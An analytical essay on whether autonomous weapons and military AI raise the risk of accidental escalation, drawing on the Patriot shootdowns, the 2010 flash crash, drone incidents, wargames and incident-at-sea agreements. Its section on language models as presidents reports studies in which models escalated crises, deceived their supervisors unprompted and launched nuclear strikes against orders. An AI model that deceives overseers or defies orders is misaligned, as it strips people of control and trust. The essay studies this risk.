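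All this is strong evidence that automated identification fails when conditions differ from those its designers had in mind, but weak evidence that such failures start wars. The shootdowns happened between allies in a war that had already begun, and nobody in London thought Washington had meant to attack. The Patriots also did their main job, as the board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successes and the ninth a probable success.

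A third incident more closely resembles the danger in the strait. A Patriot radar targeted an American F-16, and the pilot mistook it for an enemy missile system and fired on it. The Patriot's error had provoked a reasonable response, although from a person on the same side. Commanders later barred Patriot crews from using the fully automatic mode, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, an article in a military newsletter.

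### Two seconds against thirty

Suppose neither navy's software ever misidentifies anything. Blue has programmed its boats to turn towards any vessel that aims a targeting radar at them and to aim their own radar back. Red has programmed its boats to fire a warning burst at any vessel that approaches with its targeting radar on. Blue's boats return fire if anyone fires near them. Each rule is defensible on its own, but together they turn a routine radar check into an exchange of fire, even though no rule tells a boat to start a fight.

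Blue can test its boats only against its best guess at Red's rules, because Red's actual software is secret and may have changed recently. Red has the same problem. The behaviour that matters comes from the interaction between the two systems, and nobody can test them together.

Suppose each side's software responds within two seconds, while a human supervisor needs thirty seconds to notice the exchange, understand it and stop it. In that time the two sides can make fifteen responses between them. If each response is a single shot, the two sides will have fired sixteen shots, including the first, before anyone intervenes.

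The exchange grows much faster if each side answers with twice as many missiles as were just fired at it. Blue fires one, Red two, Blue four, and so on. If each side starts with fifty missiles, both will have fired all of them after fourteen seconds, while the supervisor is still working out what the first alarm meant.

These numbers are invented, and they can be too pessimistic when the boats are far apart. A missile flying at 300 metres a second takes more than half a minute to cover ten kilometres. People therefore have time to act if Red's boats respond only after something hits them, but almost none if the boats respond to a launch or a radar signal. The pace depends on both computer speed and what each navy lets its software treat as an attack.

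Thirty seconds may also be too little time for a person to decide correctly, since the Patriot crew had twice as long and still made the wrong decision. However, if both sides' software only returns fire, either side can end the exchange by not shooting. The commander who does so may already have missiles heading towards his boats.

### The market crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets provide the best-documented case of automated systems interacting to produce an outcome that none of their owners wanted. On 6 May 2010 an American fund manager set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The firm's program aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) quote the official account at length in *The Flash Crash*.

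High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, at first absorbed some of the selling, then began passing contracts back and forth among themselves. In fourteen seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. This raised the trading volume, and a program that aimed for 9 percent of the volume would respond by selling faster. The price of the E-mini fell 5.1 percent in a little over thirteen minutes.

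At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied, then rose 6.4 percent over the next 23 minutes. The fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51. The pause had given buyers enough time to return, and no one had to find and switch off the program that had started the trouble.

The pause applied to only one contract on one exchange, and some individual shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, traders completed more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 percent above or below those at 2:40. That June the US securities regulator approved a rule for all American stock markets. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes the rule as requiring every exchange to halt trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10 percent within five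 minutes.

The cause of the crash is in some dispute. Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders made it worse but did not start it. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some people in the business found the official explanation unconvincing. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an official advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short if important news broke.

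The crash makes the exchange of fire in the strait more believable, because it shows that a damaging loop can occur without a faulty program. It is weaker evidence about whether such a loop would lead to war. Falling prices usually attract buyers eventually, whereas sinking a boat gives no one a reason to de-escalate. The exchanges also cancelled many of the most extreme trades afterwards, but a missile strike can't be undone. Most importantly, all E-mini trading went through one exchange that could halt it, while Blue and Red have no shared institution that could stop both sides at once.

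### Drone boats and drones

The US Navy has had trouble getting autonomous boats to work together even when it controls all of them. In August 2025, David Jeans of Reuters reported that one boat had stalled during a test off California the previous month. While officials were trying to fix the software, another boat ran into its side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. The boats came from rival manufacturers, Saronic and BlackSea.

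A few weeks earlier, a support boat was towing another BlackSea vessel when the vessel suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and its captain went into the water, but rescuers pulled him out and he declined medical attention. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures and human error, including failed communication between the boats' onboard systems and separate steering software. The Pentagon then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers.

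The accidents show that connecting one company's software to another's can cause failures even among partners who can share their specifications. This is a reason to doubt that Blue could predict how its boats would behave around Red's. The accidents do not show that a drone fleet would start a war, because they happened in tests, which are meant to find faults, and no boat fired at anything.

In 2026 investigators in Ukraine documented civilian deaths from an autonomous attack. On 6 July a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people, one of them a 19-year-old student. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which draws on reporting by the New York Times, operators sent the drone towards the station, and its software chose a target near the end of the flight.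 Its developers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a building and exploded before reaching the tanks.

Most of this comes from Ukrainian officials and from specialists who examined the wreckage, so one side in the war supplied much of the evidence. If their account is right, the software may have identified its target correctly but failed at steering. The attack is a clear case of an autonomous weapon killing people its operators may not have aimed at. But Russia and Ukraine had already been at war for years, so we can learn little from the attack about whether such a failure could start a war.

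*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an earlier Ukrainian attack near Bakhmut, about two years before the paper, in which ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers with no reported malfunction. The drone maker said that after a launch "we know everything will be dead" in the chosen area. That confidence makes sense at a front line where only enemy soldiers are present, but it would be reckless over the strait, where fishing boats and patrol aircraft share the same few miles.

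### Does speed make war more likely?

There is no known case of machines starting a war, and the argument that they could rests largely on where military competition is heading. Horowitz and Scharre argue in their CNAS paper that if one side's weapons react faster than people can, the other side will feel pressure to take its own people out of the decision, even if it would prefer not to. American writers call the result "hyperwar", and Chinese scholars have written of a battlefield "singularity". Robert Work, then the Pentagon's deputy secretary, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors' machines made faster decisions, "even if they're bad".

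Accidents are a normal part of military operations. Horowitz and Scharre worry that, at machine speed, a small one could grow into a catastrophe before anyone had time to intervene, and that a war could become harder to end. They also expect competition to affect testing, because a government that fears its rival will deploy first has a reason to cut its own tests short. This makes accidents more likely during a crisis, when they are most dangerous.

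They also argue that people are better at following vague orders. A captain can be told to defend his country's claims without starting a war, and will understand what that means when a helicopter flies too close. A weapon follows its programming even if the situation has changed since someone wrote it. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2021, because the best language models interpret such instructions fairly well. But small weapons may not carry such a model. The computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone costs a few hundred dollars, and researchers who examined it found code listing the kinds of object the drone was supposed to attack.

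People also make dangerous mistakes. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computers had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but sailors under stress told their captain that it was descending towards them. The airliner might have been saved if the crew had relied more on their computers, although less reliance on automation might have saved the Tornado.

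Friendly fire destroyed three American F-15Es over Kuwait during the 2026 campaign against Iran, according to congressional data cited in Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026). On 4 December an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz. The military's preliminary explanation was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (CBS News, *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz*, 2026), which could mean a pilot's error, a sensor's error or both. Judging autonomous weapons fairly would require comparing their error rate with that of people in the same conditions, but such figures are scarce.

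Horowitz and Scharre accept part of this reply, noting that machines feel no fear and have no reluctance to admit that an earlier decision was wrong. Blue could also program an uncrewed boat not to fire until something had hit it, an order few captains would want to give on a ship with two hundred people on board.

This is a good answer to the danger of panic, but only if Blue chooses the patient rule, and a navy that bought its boats for their speed may not. It also doesn't remove the danger of interaction, because nobody panicked in the fourteen-second exchange. Autonomy could well reduce the number of accidents in ordinary patrols and still make the rare serious incident much worse.

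### Which treaty duty would have helped?

Zaporizhzhia is the clearest case in which following existing law could have prevented deaths, without any new rule about autonomy. International humanitarian law already required Russia to attack only military targets and to take precautions to spare civilians. Russia might argue that the fuel served its enemy's army, but it would still have had to weigh the risk of using experimental software in a city. Commanders who took that duty seriously could have called off the attack.

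The 1972 collision regulations, a treaty that sets traffic rules rather than arms control, also applied to the collision off California. They require warships and merchant ships to keep a proper look-out and stay clear of vessels that cannot manoeuvre. The Navy presumably wanted its boats to do this, but the legal duty could not repair the connection between two pieces of software.

It is hard to find any legal duty that would have saved the Tornado. The CFE Treaty applied only in Europe, not Kuwait, and did not limit air defence missiles. Humanitarian law protects civilians, not an ally's warplane. The closest is a 1977 rule that obliges states to review whether international law would prohibit a new weapon. Britain has accepted that rule and the United States has not, but the Patriot would have passed such a review anyway, since shooting down missiles is lawful. Narrower criteria in the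 computer, a working radio link or the IFF codes that were missing might each have saved the aircraft, and all three were within the coalition's control.

Blue and Red would most need the remedy used in the market crash, when a rule the exchange had written in advance stopped every trader for five seconds. The 1907 mine convention similarly requires drifting mines to become harmless, but it allows an hour and applies to each mine separately. No conventional arms control treaty obliges Blue and Red to build a pause into their boats' software or to tell each other what will make those boats open fire.

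## Misread intentions and a lower threshold for force

Even if a pause stopped the shooting in the strait, Red's admirals would still have to decide whether Blue had ordered the attack on their helicopter, and autonomy makes that harder to judge. Autonomy also changes what a government risks when it sends boats into the strait or lets the other side shoot first.

### What Red can see

To the crew of a Red destroyer, a deliberate attack looks the same as a mistaken one. If a crewed frigate had fired, Red might have had other clues. The frigate's captain might have warned the helicopter off by radio, and Red's listening posts might have intercepted an order before the attack or agitated voices after it. An uncrewed boat that attacks by itself needs no order and has no crew for Red to overhear.

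The boat's action could also result from neither a direct order nor a malfunction, since Blue's admirals had approved its rules and nothing on the boat had broken. If Red then asks whether Blue meant to attack, an honest answer will be long and sound evasive.

People sometimes judge a machine correctly under pressure. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, recalls the night in 1983 when the Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. But Petrov was judging his own side's equipment, while Red's officers would have to judge Blue's without having seen its code or test results.

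### The malfunction excuse

Suppose Blue announces that a software fault caused the attack. How far this should change Red's mind depends on how often Blue would make the same announcement if it were lying. Let p be the probability Red gave to a mistake before the announcement, a the chance that Blue would blame software after a real mistake, and d the chance that it would do so after a deliberate attack. Red's new estimate should be

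pa / (pa + (1 − p)d).

Suppose Red initially saw a 50 percent chance that the attack was a mistake. If Blue would blame software after every real mistake and after nine in ten deliberate attacks, hearing that explanation would raise Red's estimate only to about 53 percent, so the explanation alone is very weak evidence. If Blue also took a step that it would take after every real mistake but only one in five deliberate attacks, the estimate would rise to about 83 percent.

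Blue could, for instance, withdraw all fifty boats or hand over the recordings from the boat that fired. Either step would put even an honest government at a disadvantage. A withdrawal would leave the strait to Red for a while, and Red might learn from the recordings how to fool the other forty-nine boats. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes the same obstacle for automated nuclear systems, saying that a state would be very unlikely to share the source code for fear that an enemy would find a weakness in it.

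A government could also plan to use this excuse dishonestly. Blue could send its boats to harass Red's ships, see how Red reacts, and blame a faulty update if the reaction is worse than it expected. No state is known to have done this with an autonomous weapon, but an argument over Poland in 2025 was fairly similar.

On the night of 9–10 September 2025, about twenty Russian drones crossed into Poland. NATO aircraft shot some of them down, and nobody died. Russia's defence ministry said it had not planned to strike anything in Poland. Belarus suggested that electronic jamming had sent the drones off course. President Trump said the incursion could have been a mistake, but Donald Tusk, the Polish prime minister, replied that it was not. Poland asked its allies for formal consultations, and NATO strengthened its air defences in the east.

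The Polish case relied heavily on the number of drones, since twenty seem less likely than one to have strayed by accident. That reasoning is good if the errors are independent, but jamming can mislead many drones at once, just as a single day of haze could mislead all fifty of Blue's boats. The number is therefore weaker evidence of intent than it first appears. The allies never agreed in public on what Russia had intended, and they responded with patrols rather than retaliation. Their response might have been different if a drone had hit a block of flats.

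A government may not be very forgiving even if it believes that an attack was an accident. *Algorithms and Influence: Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Decision-Making* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, 2022) reports two survey experiments with American national security experts. The experts judged an accident that killed American troops more deserving of retaliation when it involved a rival's AI-enabled weapon than when it involved only human operators. One plausible reason is that a tired sailor's error looks like bad luck, while letting software fire looks like recklessness by the government that allowed it. If Red's admirals think the same way, blaming the software could be worse than blaming a sailor, even when the software was at fault.

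The experts were answering a survey, and all of them came from one country. An admiral with a real fleet at risk may be more or less forgiving. Still, the result counts against the common assumption that blaming a machine makes it easy for both governments to back down.

### When restraint looks like weakness

Governments in a crisis also communicate through what their forces do. Red might turn off its targeting radars and pull its ships back five miles to show that it wants to talk. A Blue captain would probably wonder why, but Blue's autonomous boats would follow if they were programmed to keep every Red ship within missile range.

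In the RAND commentary *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), Burgess Laird writes that weapons programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity might treat a lull as a chance to press the attack, or mistake a show of resolve for preparations to strike. Laird concedes that people misread such signals too. Blue could write a rule telling its boats to hold still when Red's ships retreat, but Red's next gesture might be one that no engineer had thought of. And if Red discovers the rule, it can use a false retreat to freeze Blue's boats.

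Some evidence comes from a wargame that RAND ran for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), in which players acted out a regional conflict and all sides had autonomous systems. In the scenario, which lead researcher Yuna Wong describes in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against China, the dominant power in the region. The machines escalated in ways that the players did not expect and could not manage, and people died in the scenario. The designers had wondered whether machines might destroy only each other without anyone caring much. Wong said the first deaths "really raised the temperature" and changed the game from then on.

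RAND concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially signals of de-escalation. That seems right for weapons with fixed rules, but one wargame cannot establish it. The game's designers decided what the machines could do, and they ran no matching game with crewed forces to show how much of the escalation came from autonomy. RAND called the study exploratory.

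The players also signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had. This resembles an old bargaining tactic in which a leader makes a threat more believable by giving up the power to call it off. For example, Blue could announce that from midnight its boats will fire without human approval on anything that comes within two miles. Red would then have to worry about the boats even if it was sure that Blue's president would back down.

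Schwartz and Horowitz tested how automating nuclear launch affects responses to a threat, surveying more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public. In the scenario, Russia invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack if NATO intervened. Some respondents read that people controlled the launch, and others read that an automated system did. Automation made members of the public 13 percentage points more likely to believe the threat. It made the MPs nine points more willing to back down, even though they did not, on average, find the automated threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less certain about the risk, partly because nobody can bargain with a computer.

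A conventional threat has far smaller stakes, so the effect in the strait could be quite different. Blue would also have trouble proving that it had switched the boats over, because the change is invisible from outside, as it is on a Phalanx gun. Blue could therefore bluff, and Red could wrongly assume a bluff and sail inside the two miles.

### When nobody is on board

The example so far has assumed that the boats are already in the strait. Blue might never have sent them if each had needed a crew of twenty. A president who orders sailors into disputed water has to consider that they may be killed or captured, and how that would affect the next election. These worries mostly disappear when the boats are uncrewed. Lin-Greenberg (2025), in *The Remote Revolution*, argues that drones therefore make conflict more frequent. He calls this a moral hazard, according to Boston University's account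 of a talk he gave there, also titled *The Remote Revolution*.

The other side's threshold for force also falls when the target is uncrewed. In 2023, Russian pilots forced an American MQ-9 drone to crash into the Black Sea (Breaking Defense, *Avoiding accidental armageddon*, 2024). They might have hesitated to do the same to an aircraft with Americans on board. In another of Lin-Greenberg's wargames, players were more likely to shoot down a rival's drone if they expected little retaliation. RAND found that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. An adversary would expect a much more serious response to sinking a ship with two hundred sailors aboard than to sinking an empty boat.

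CNAS thought the threshold for force could also rise, because leaders might see AI systems as uniquely dangerous and use them more carefully. That may be true of a new and unreliable weapon, but it seems less likely for a cheap autonomous boat that a navy has used for years.

But losing a drone also provokes less retaliation than losing a crewed aircraft, so a lower threshold for force does not have to mean more wars. Lin-Greenberg begins with two cases from 2015. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

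### Seven teams and one missing aircraft

Because two incidents can differ in many ways, Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, ran the same crisis several times and changed only whether the plane that was shot down had a crew. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience, of various ranks, to seven teams. Each team acted as an American planning staff and had thirty minutes to advise a senior commander after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an American reconnaissance plane over the territory of an American ally. Four teams were told that the plane was a Predator drone, and three that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died.

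| What the teams proposed or discussed | Lost a drone (4 teams) | Lost a crew (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Military strikes in retaliation | 0 | 3 |
| A military operation to recover remains or wreckage | 1, only "if easy" | 2 |
| A wish to weaken Katunia's forces | 0 | 3 |
| Fear that retaliation would escalate the crisis | 4 | 2 |
| Fear of looking weak | 3 | 2 |

The teams that lost a drone joked about it. One officer asked where to bury the survivors, and another player suggested sending Katunia a bill. They still proposed protests at the United Nations, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights and a show of force, and one team threatened strikes if it lost another drone. An army colonel on a team that lost a crew said that "the gloves are off". But the players on the teams that lost a crew chose limited targets, such as a single missile site, and some argued for waiting.

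Only seven teams took part, but all three in the crewed group proposed strikes and none of the other four did. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three teams were going to propose strikes anyway, random assignment would put exactly those three in the crewed group one time in 35, or about 3 percent of the time.

Lin-Greenberg then gave a similar scenario to 158 American military officers in a survey. Their five options ranged from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses when the aircraft was a drone than when it was crewed, even if the pilot was rescued, so deaths alone do not explain the difference.

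The main weakness is that the participants were all American and gave military advice without having to face voters or an angry legislature. They were also planning for the world's richest air force, which can absorb the loss of a Predator drone. Lin-Greenberg expects a state with few drones to lose patience sooner, and expects repeated losses to provoke a stronger response than a single loss.

The studies are also limited as evidence about autonomous weapons because they measured anger at losing a machine, whereas the accident in the strait began with a machine that killed people. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's experiment tested the second situation and found harsher reactions. The results suggest that Blue would react mildly if Red sank one of its empty boats, while Red would be angrier about its dead pilots than if a Blue sailor had shot them down. Which effect matters more depends on how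 often uncrewed weapons destroy each other and how often they kill people.

The frequency of incidents matters too. Suppose crewed patrols would produce ten dangerous incidents a year, each with a 2 percent chance of leading to war. The chance of at least one war that year would be 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 percent. If drones cut the risk per incident to 0.5 percent but raised the number of incidents to 40, the chance would be 1 − 0.995^40, still about 18 percent. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But they show how Lin-Greenberg could be right that each drone incident is less likely to lead to war, even if drones left the overall danger unchanged.

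### Iran in 2019, India and Pakistan in 2025

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone that cost about $130 million. President Trump approved strikes on Iran, then called them off shortly before they were due to begin. He said they would have been out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned drone, and that a crew would have made a big difference. The United States carried out a cyberattack instead.

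The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) concludes that the absence of a crew kept the incident from starting a broader war. Trump's own explanation supports this, and a leader's stated reason rarely matches a theory so closely. But he had approved the strikes knowing that the aircraft was empty. The missing crew gave him a reason to stop, but another president, or Trump at another time, might not have acted on it.

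The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 fits the theory less well. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India struck targets in Pakistan with missiles on 7 May and lost aircraft in the air battle that followed. Over the next two days both countries sent large numbers of drones across the border. Pakistan said it had shot down dozens of Israeli-made Harops, and India said Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 drones in a single night. By 10 May the two countries were firing missiles at each other's air bases. They agreed to a ceasefire the same day.

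Drones allowed both governments to keep attacking without risking more pilots, which suggests a lower threshold for force. They may also have delayed something worse, because each side could respond without killing many people, but any calming effect lasted about two days. Because the crisis began with deaths on the ground and in the air, it can't clearly show how states respond to losing only machines. The missile strikes might have come just as quickly without drones.

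None of these incidents is an established case of autonomous targeting. The Global Hawk carried no weapons, and Iran fired on it. The Harop is a successor to the Harpy, but an operator can choose its target by camera, and there is no public evidence that any Harop used in May 2025 chose its own target. The drones over Poland most likely followed routes that people had set before launch. The incidents are useful evidence of how governments react when an aircraft has no crew, but much weaker evidence of how a government would react to an attack that no person had chosen.

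### The advantage of shooting first

Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, expect autonomous weapons to cause an arms race that weakens crisis stability, because the software spreads easily and each side will fear being slower. By 2016 the Pentagon had demonstrated a swarm of 103 small drones that flew in formation and made collective decisions. An armed swarm could hit many targets at once, before the side under attack had time to respond.

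Accurate weapons can make firing first decisive. Suppose Blue and Red each have fifty boats with one missile apiece, and each missile has an 80 percent chance of sinking the boat it aims at. If Blue fires first, it sinks about forty of Red's boats, and Red's remaining ten fire back and sink eight. Blue ends with 42 boats and Red with 10. If Red fires first, the result is reversed. If the missiles hit only 10 percent of the time, each side ends with about 45 boats, so firing first hardly matters.

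The worse a navy expects to fare if the other side shoots first, the less suspicion it takes to start a war. Suppose Red's admirals value continued peace at 100, a war in which they shoot first at 60, and a war in which Blue shoots first at 0. If q is the chance that Blue is about to attack, waiting is worth 100(1 − q) to Red, so attacking is better once q exceeds 40 percent. If Red could survive a first strike well enough to value that war at 50 instead of 0, it would attack only when q exceeded 80 percent. Red could reach the lower threshold even if neither navy wanted a war. An ambiguous manoeuvre by Blue's boats, or an apology that Red does not believe, could push q above 40 percent but leave it far below 80 percent.

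Red could remove Blue's advantage by programming its boats to fire as soon as they detect a launch. All its missiles would then be in the air before Blue's arrived, and both sides would end with about ten boats. Blue would have much less reason to attack deliberately, but a false alarm would now start a battle that destroyed most of both fleets.

Uncrewed weapons may also make a first strike less attractive, because fifty small boats scattered across a strait are harder to destroy than one frigate. Horowitz argues that uncrewed aircraft and submarines with nuclear weapons could also be harder to destroy, since they could stay away from their bases for months. He thinks most states will refuse to build them for fear of losing control, with Russia as a large exception. A swarm's effect on stability therefore depends on whether it is better at finding and hitting the other side's forces or at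 surviving.

### Radars that serve two purposes

This problem is most dangerous when a country uses the same equipment for conventional and nuclear war. Laird imagines a war in the Baltic region around 2030, in which Russia has invaded and NATO is trying to drive it out. NATO sends autonomous swarms against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. NATO considers this an ordinary step in a conventional campaign, but Russia's nuclear forces also depend on its air defences and command networks. Russian leaders may therefore conclude that NATO is preparing to disarm them, and may consider using nuclear weapons while they still can.

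Cruise missiles could cause the same fear, and Laird notes that Russia already sees American precision weapons as a threat to its nuclear forces. Autonomy would add to that fear if swarms could find mobile missile launchers and attack them immediately. Algorithms that combine information from many drones and sensors might track such launchers almost continuously, or help find submarines.

Horowitz doubts that this would work in practice. An attacker would have to locate every launcher at once, pass the positions to its weapons and strike before the launchers moved, while the defender was trying to hide them. At sea, small underwater drones have limited power, and communicating through water is difficult. He also points out that nuclear states already plan for losing a conventional war quickly. He expects that a government confident that its nuclear forces would survive an attack is less likely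 to take dangerous risks with AI. He admits that no empirical evidence yet settles the question, and that shared command systems complicate the reassuring argument.

These objections strongly challenge the claim that swarms could disarm Russia, but Russia's leaders might still fear it, particularly if their radars were failing during a war. In May 2025 conventional Indian missiles struck Pakistan's Nur Khan air base, close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. No swarm was involved, and Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons. But its leaders had to judge within hours whether a strike so close to the headquarters was a warning, a coincidence or the first step towards something larger.

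### Language models as presidents

Red's admirals might ask an AI system for advice about the helicopter. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues studied how such systems behave in simulated crises by giving five language models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, the role of national decision-makers. Each could negotiate, send messages, invade, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, and another model simulated the consequences. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that all five tended to escalate early on, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, and nuclear attacks were rare.

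Those models are now old. In 2025 Xu and colleagues tested twelve later ones, including o1 and Claude 3.5, and found that better reasoning did not remove the problem. Some models deceived their supervisors without being told to, or launched a nuclear strike against orders.

For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95 percent of the games, although all-out nuclear attacks were rare. The models tried to deceive each other and reasoned at length about what the other side believed. None ever chose to give in, even when losing badly. GPT-5.2 seemed restrained in games with no fixed end, but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

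The last result is the most worrying for anyone who wants to use such a model as an adviser, because a test without a deadline would have made the model look safe. The 95 percent figure is harder to interpret because the models were playing a nuclear crisis game in which using the weapons was an allowed move and no real lives were at stake. No people played the same games for comparison, so it is also unclear how much of the escalation came from the models and how much from the rules.

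People may not follow AI advice blindly. In the first of their two experiments, Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg found experts less willing to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had. According to the VCU Wilder School, Christopher Whyte ran two large crisis simulations with military and policy professionals. When an AI system could make decisions itself, participants hesitated, felt less certain and asked for more intelligence. When it was only a tactical aid, they behaved much as they would in a traditional crisis. This caution may depend on having enough time, since the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide and trusted their computer.

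All of these language-model simulations concern a government's advice or decisions, whereas the software on Blue's boat only recognises targets. It does not assess the intentions of Red's president, and it cannot choose to negotiate. How readily a model uses nuclear weapons in a game does not indicate how often the boat will mistake a helicopter for a missile. But the model's behaviour could matter a great deal an hour after such a mistake, if Red's admirals ask a similar model whether Blue meant to attack.

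## Incident agreements and confidence-building measures

Red's admirals could also ask Blue. During the Cold War, American and Soviet officers negotiated agreements that let rival forces ask each other such questions quickly and reduced the need to ask. These agreements govern how armed forces behave and communicate when they meet, and do not limit weapons. They therefore come closer to addressing the problem in the strait than any ceiling on tanks or aircraft.

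Confidence-building measures include hotlines, advance notice of exercises and agreed signals at sea. In *AI and International Security*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Puscas describes them as flexible tools for reducing ambiguity and mistrust between states or preventing escalation.

### The 1972 agreement

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships sometimes collided, and ships and aircraft on both sides made threatening moves. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement at a summit in Moscow in May 1972.

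The agreement requires both navies to follow the ordinary traffic rules of the sea, and adds rules for things merchant ships do not do. A ship that shadows another must stay far enough away to avoid a collision. Crews may not simulate an attack by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, or light up their bridges. Pilots may not make mock attacks on ships or perform aerobatics over them. According to the Federation of American Scientists, each side also usually gives three to five days' notice of anything that might endanger ships or aircraft.

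The U.S. and Russian navies have a shared code that their ships use to signal what they intend to do when manoeuvring near each other. A captain sends the group YV1 to show that the next signals come from this code. Officers can also use the radio, with call signs such as "Russian warship", according to the U.S. Navy's guide for commanders, *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008).

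When an incident occurs, the captain reports it, and naval staff can raise it with the other navy's attaché, the officer who represents that navy at its embassy. The U.S. Navy does not treat these conversations as diplomatic protests. The ship sends a full report within 15 working days, with charts and preferably video, and the two navies review the incidents at an annual meeting.

In spring 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, this routine nearly broke down. The United States accused Soviet forces of six violations in eight days around the *Harlan County*, an American landing ship watching exercises in the Barents Sea. Two more incidents followed, and the head of the US Navy considered postponing the May meeting in Moscow. A Pentagon legal adviser argued that the meeting was the place to seek redress for violations, so the Americans went, but they declined the usual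 entertainment outside the capital. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) also reports that the Soviet officers kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

John Lehman, the US navy secretary, said in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at these meetings, "those practices stopped". The Americans in turn changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers. In 1985 Lehman said that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. He had some reason to praise an arrangement his own navy took part in, and better relations in the 1970s may explain part of the drop. But he was speaking during one of the tensest periods of the Cold War, when he could easily have blamed Moscow if the agreement had been failing.

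The agreement renews automatically every three years unless one side gives notice, and neither has. *Pub. 102* (2020), the American edition of the international signal book, contains an updated version of the shared code. The last publicly reported annual meeting, however, took place in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). That autumn the two countries suspended high-level military contacts and did not agree to restore them until February 2026, as gCaptain's *US and Russia Reestablish Military Hotline After 3 Years of Silence* (2026) reports.

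### Accidents, exercises and chance meetings

In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other immediately about any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. Each also promised to notify the other before launching missiles beyond its own territory in the other's direction. The agreement, which has no end date and remains in force, is a rare case of rivals promising to report their own accidents. It covers only nuclear dangers, so a similar agreement would not oblige Blue to report the loss of a helicopter.

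A 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities extended the naval model to land and territorial waters. It covers straying into the other side's territory, using lasers dangerously, jamming the other side's command networks, and hindering its forces in a "special caution area" that both sides have designated. If one side's forces detect harmful jamming and suspect the other side, they may contact the other side's forces, who must stop it quickly if they find that they are causing it. This procedure matters for uncrewed boats because jamming can cut them off from their supervisors. Either side can leave on six months' notice, according to the text in the United Nations Treaty Series, *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (1990). Neither has announced that it is leaving.

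The Vienna Document is a set of political commitments among the states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which include Russia, the United States and nearly all of Europe. These states exchange information about their forces and give notice of large exercises. A state worried by unusual military activity can demand an explanation from the state responsible, which must reply within 48 hours. It can then request a meeting within another 48 hours. Participants also name contact points and promptly report hazardous military incidents (Raynova, 2016, *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*).

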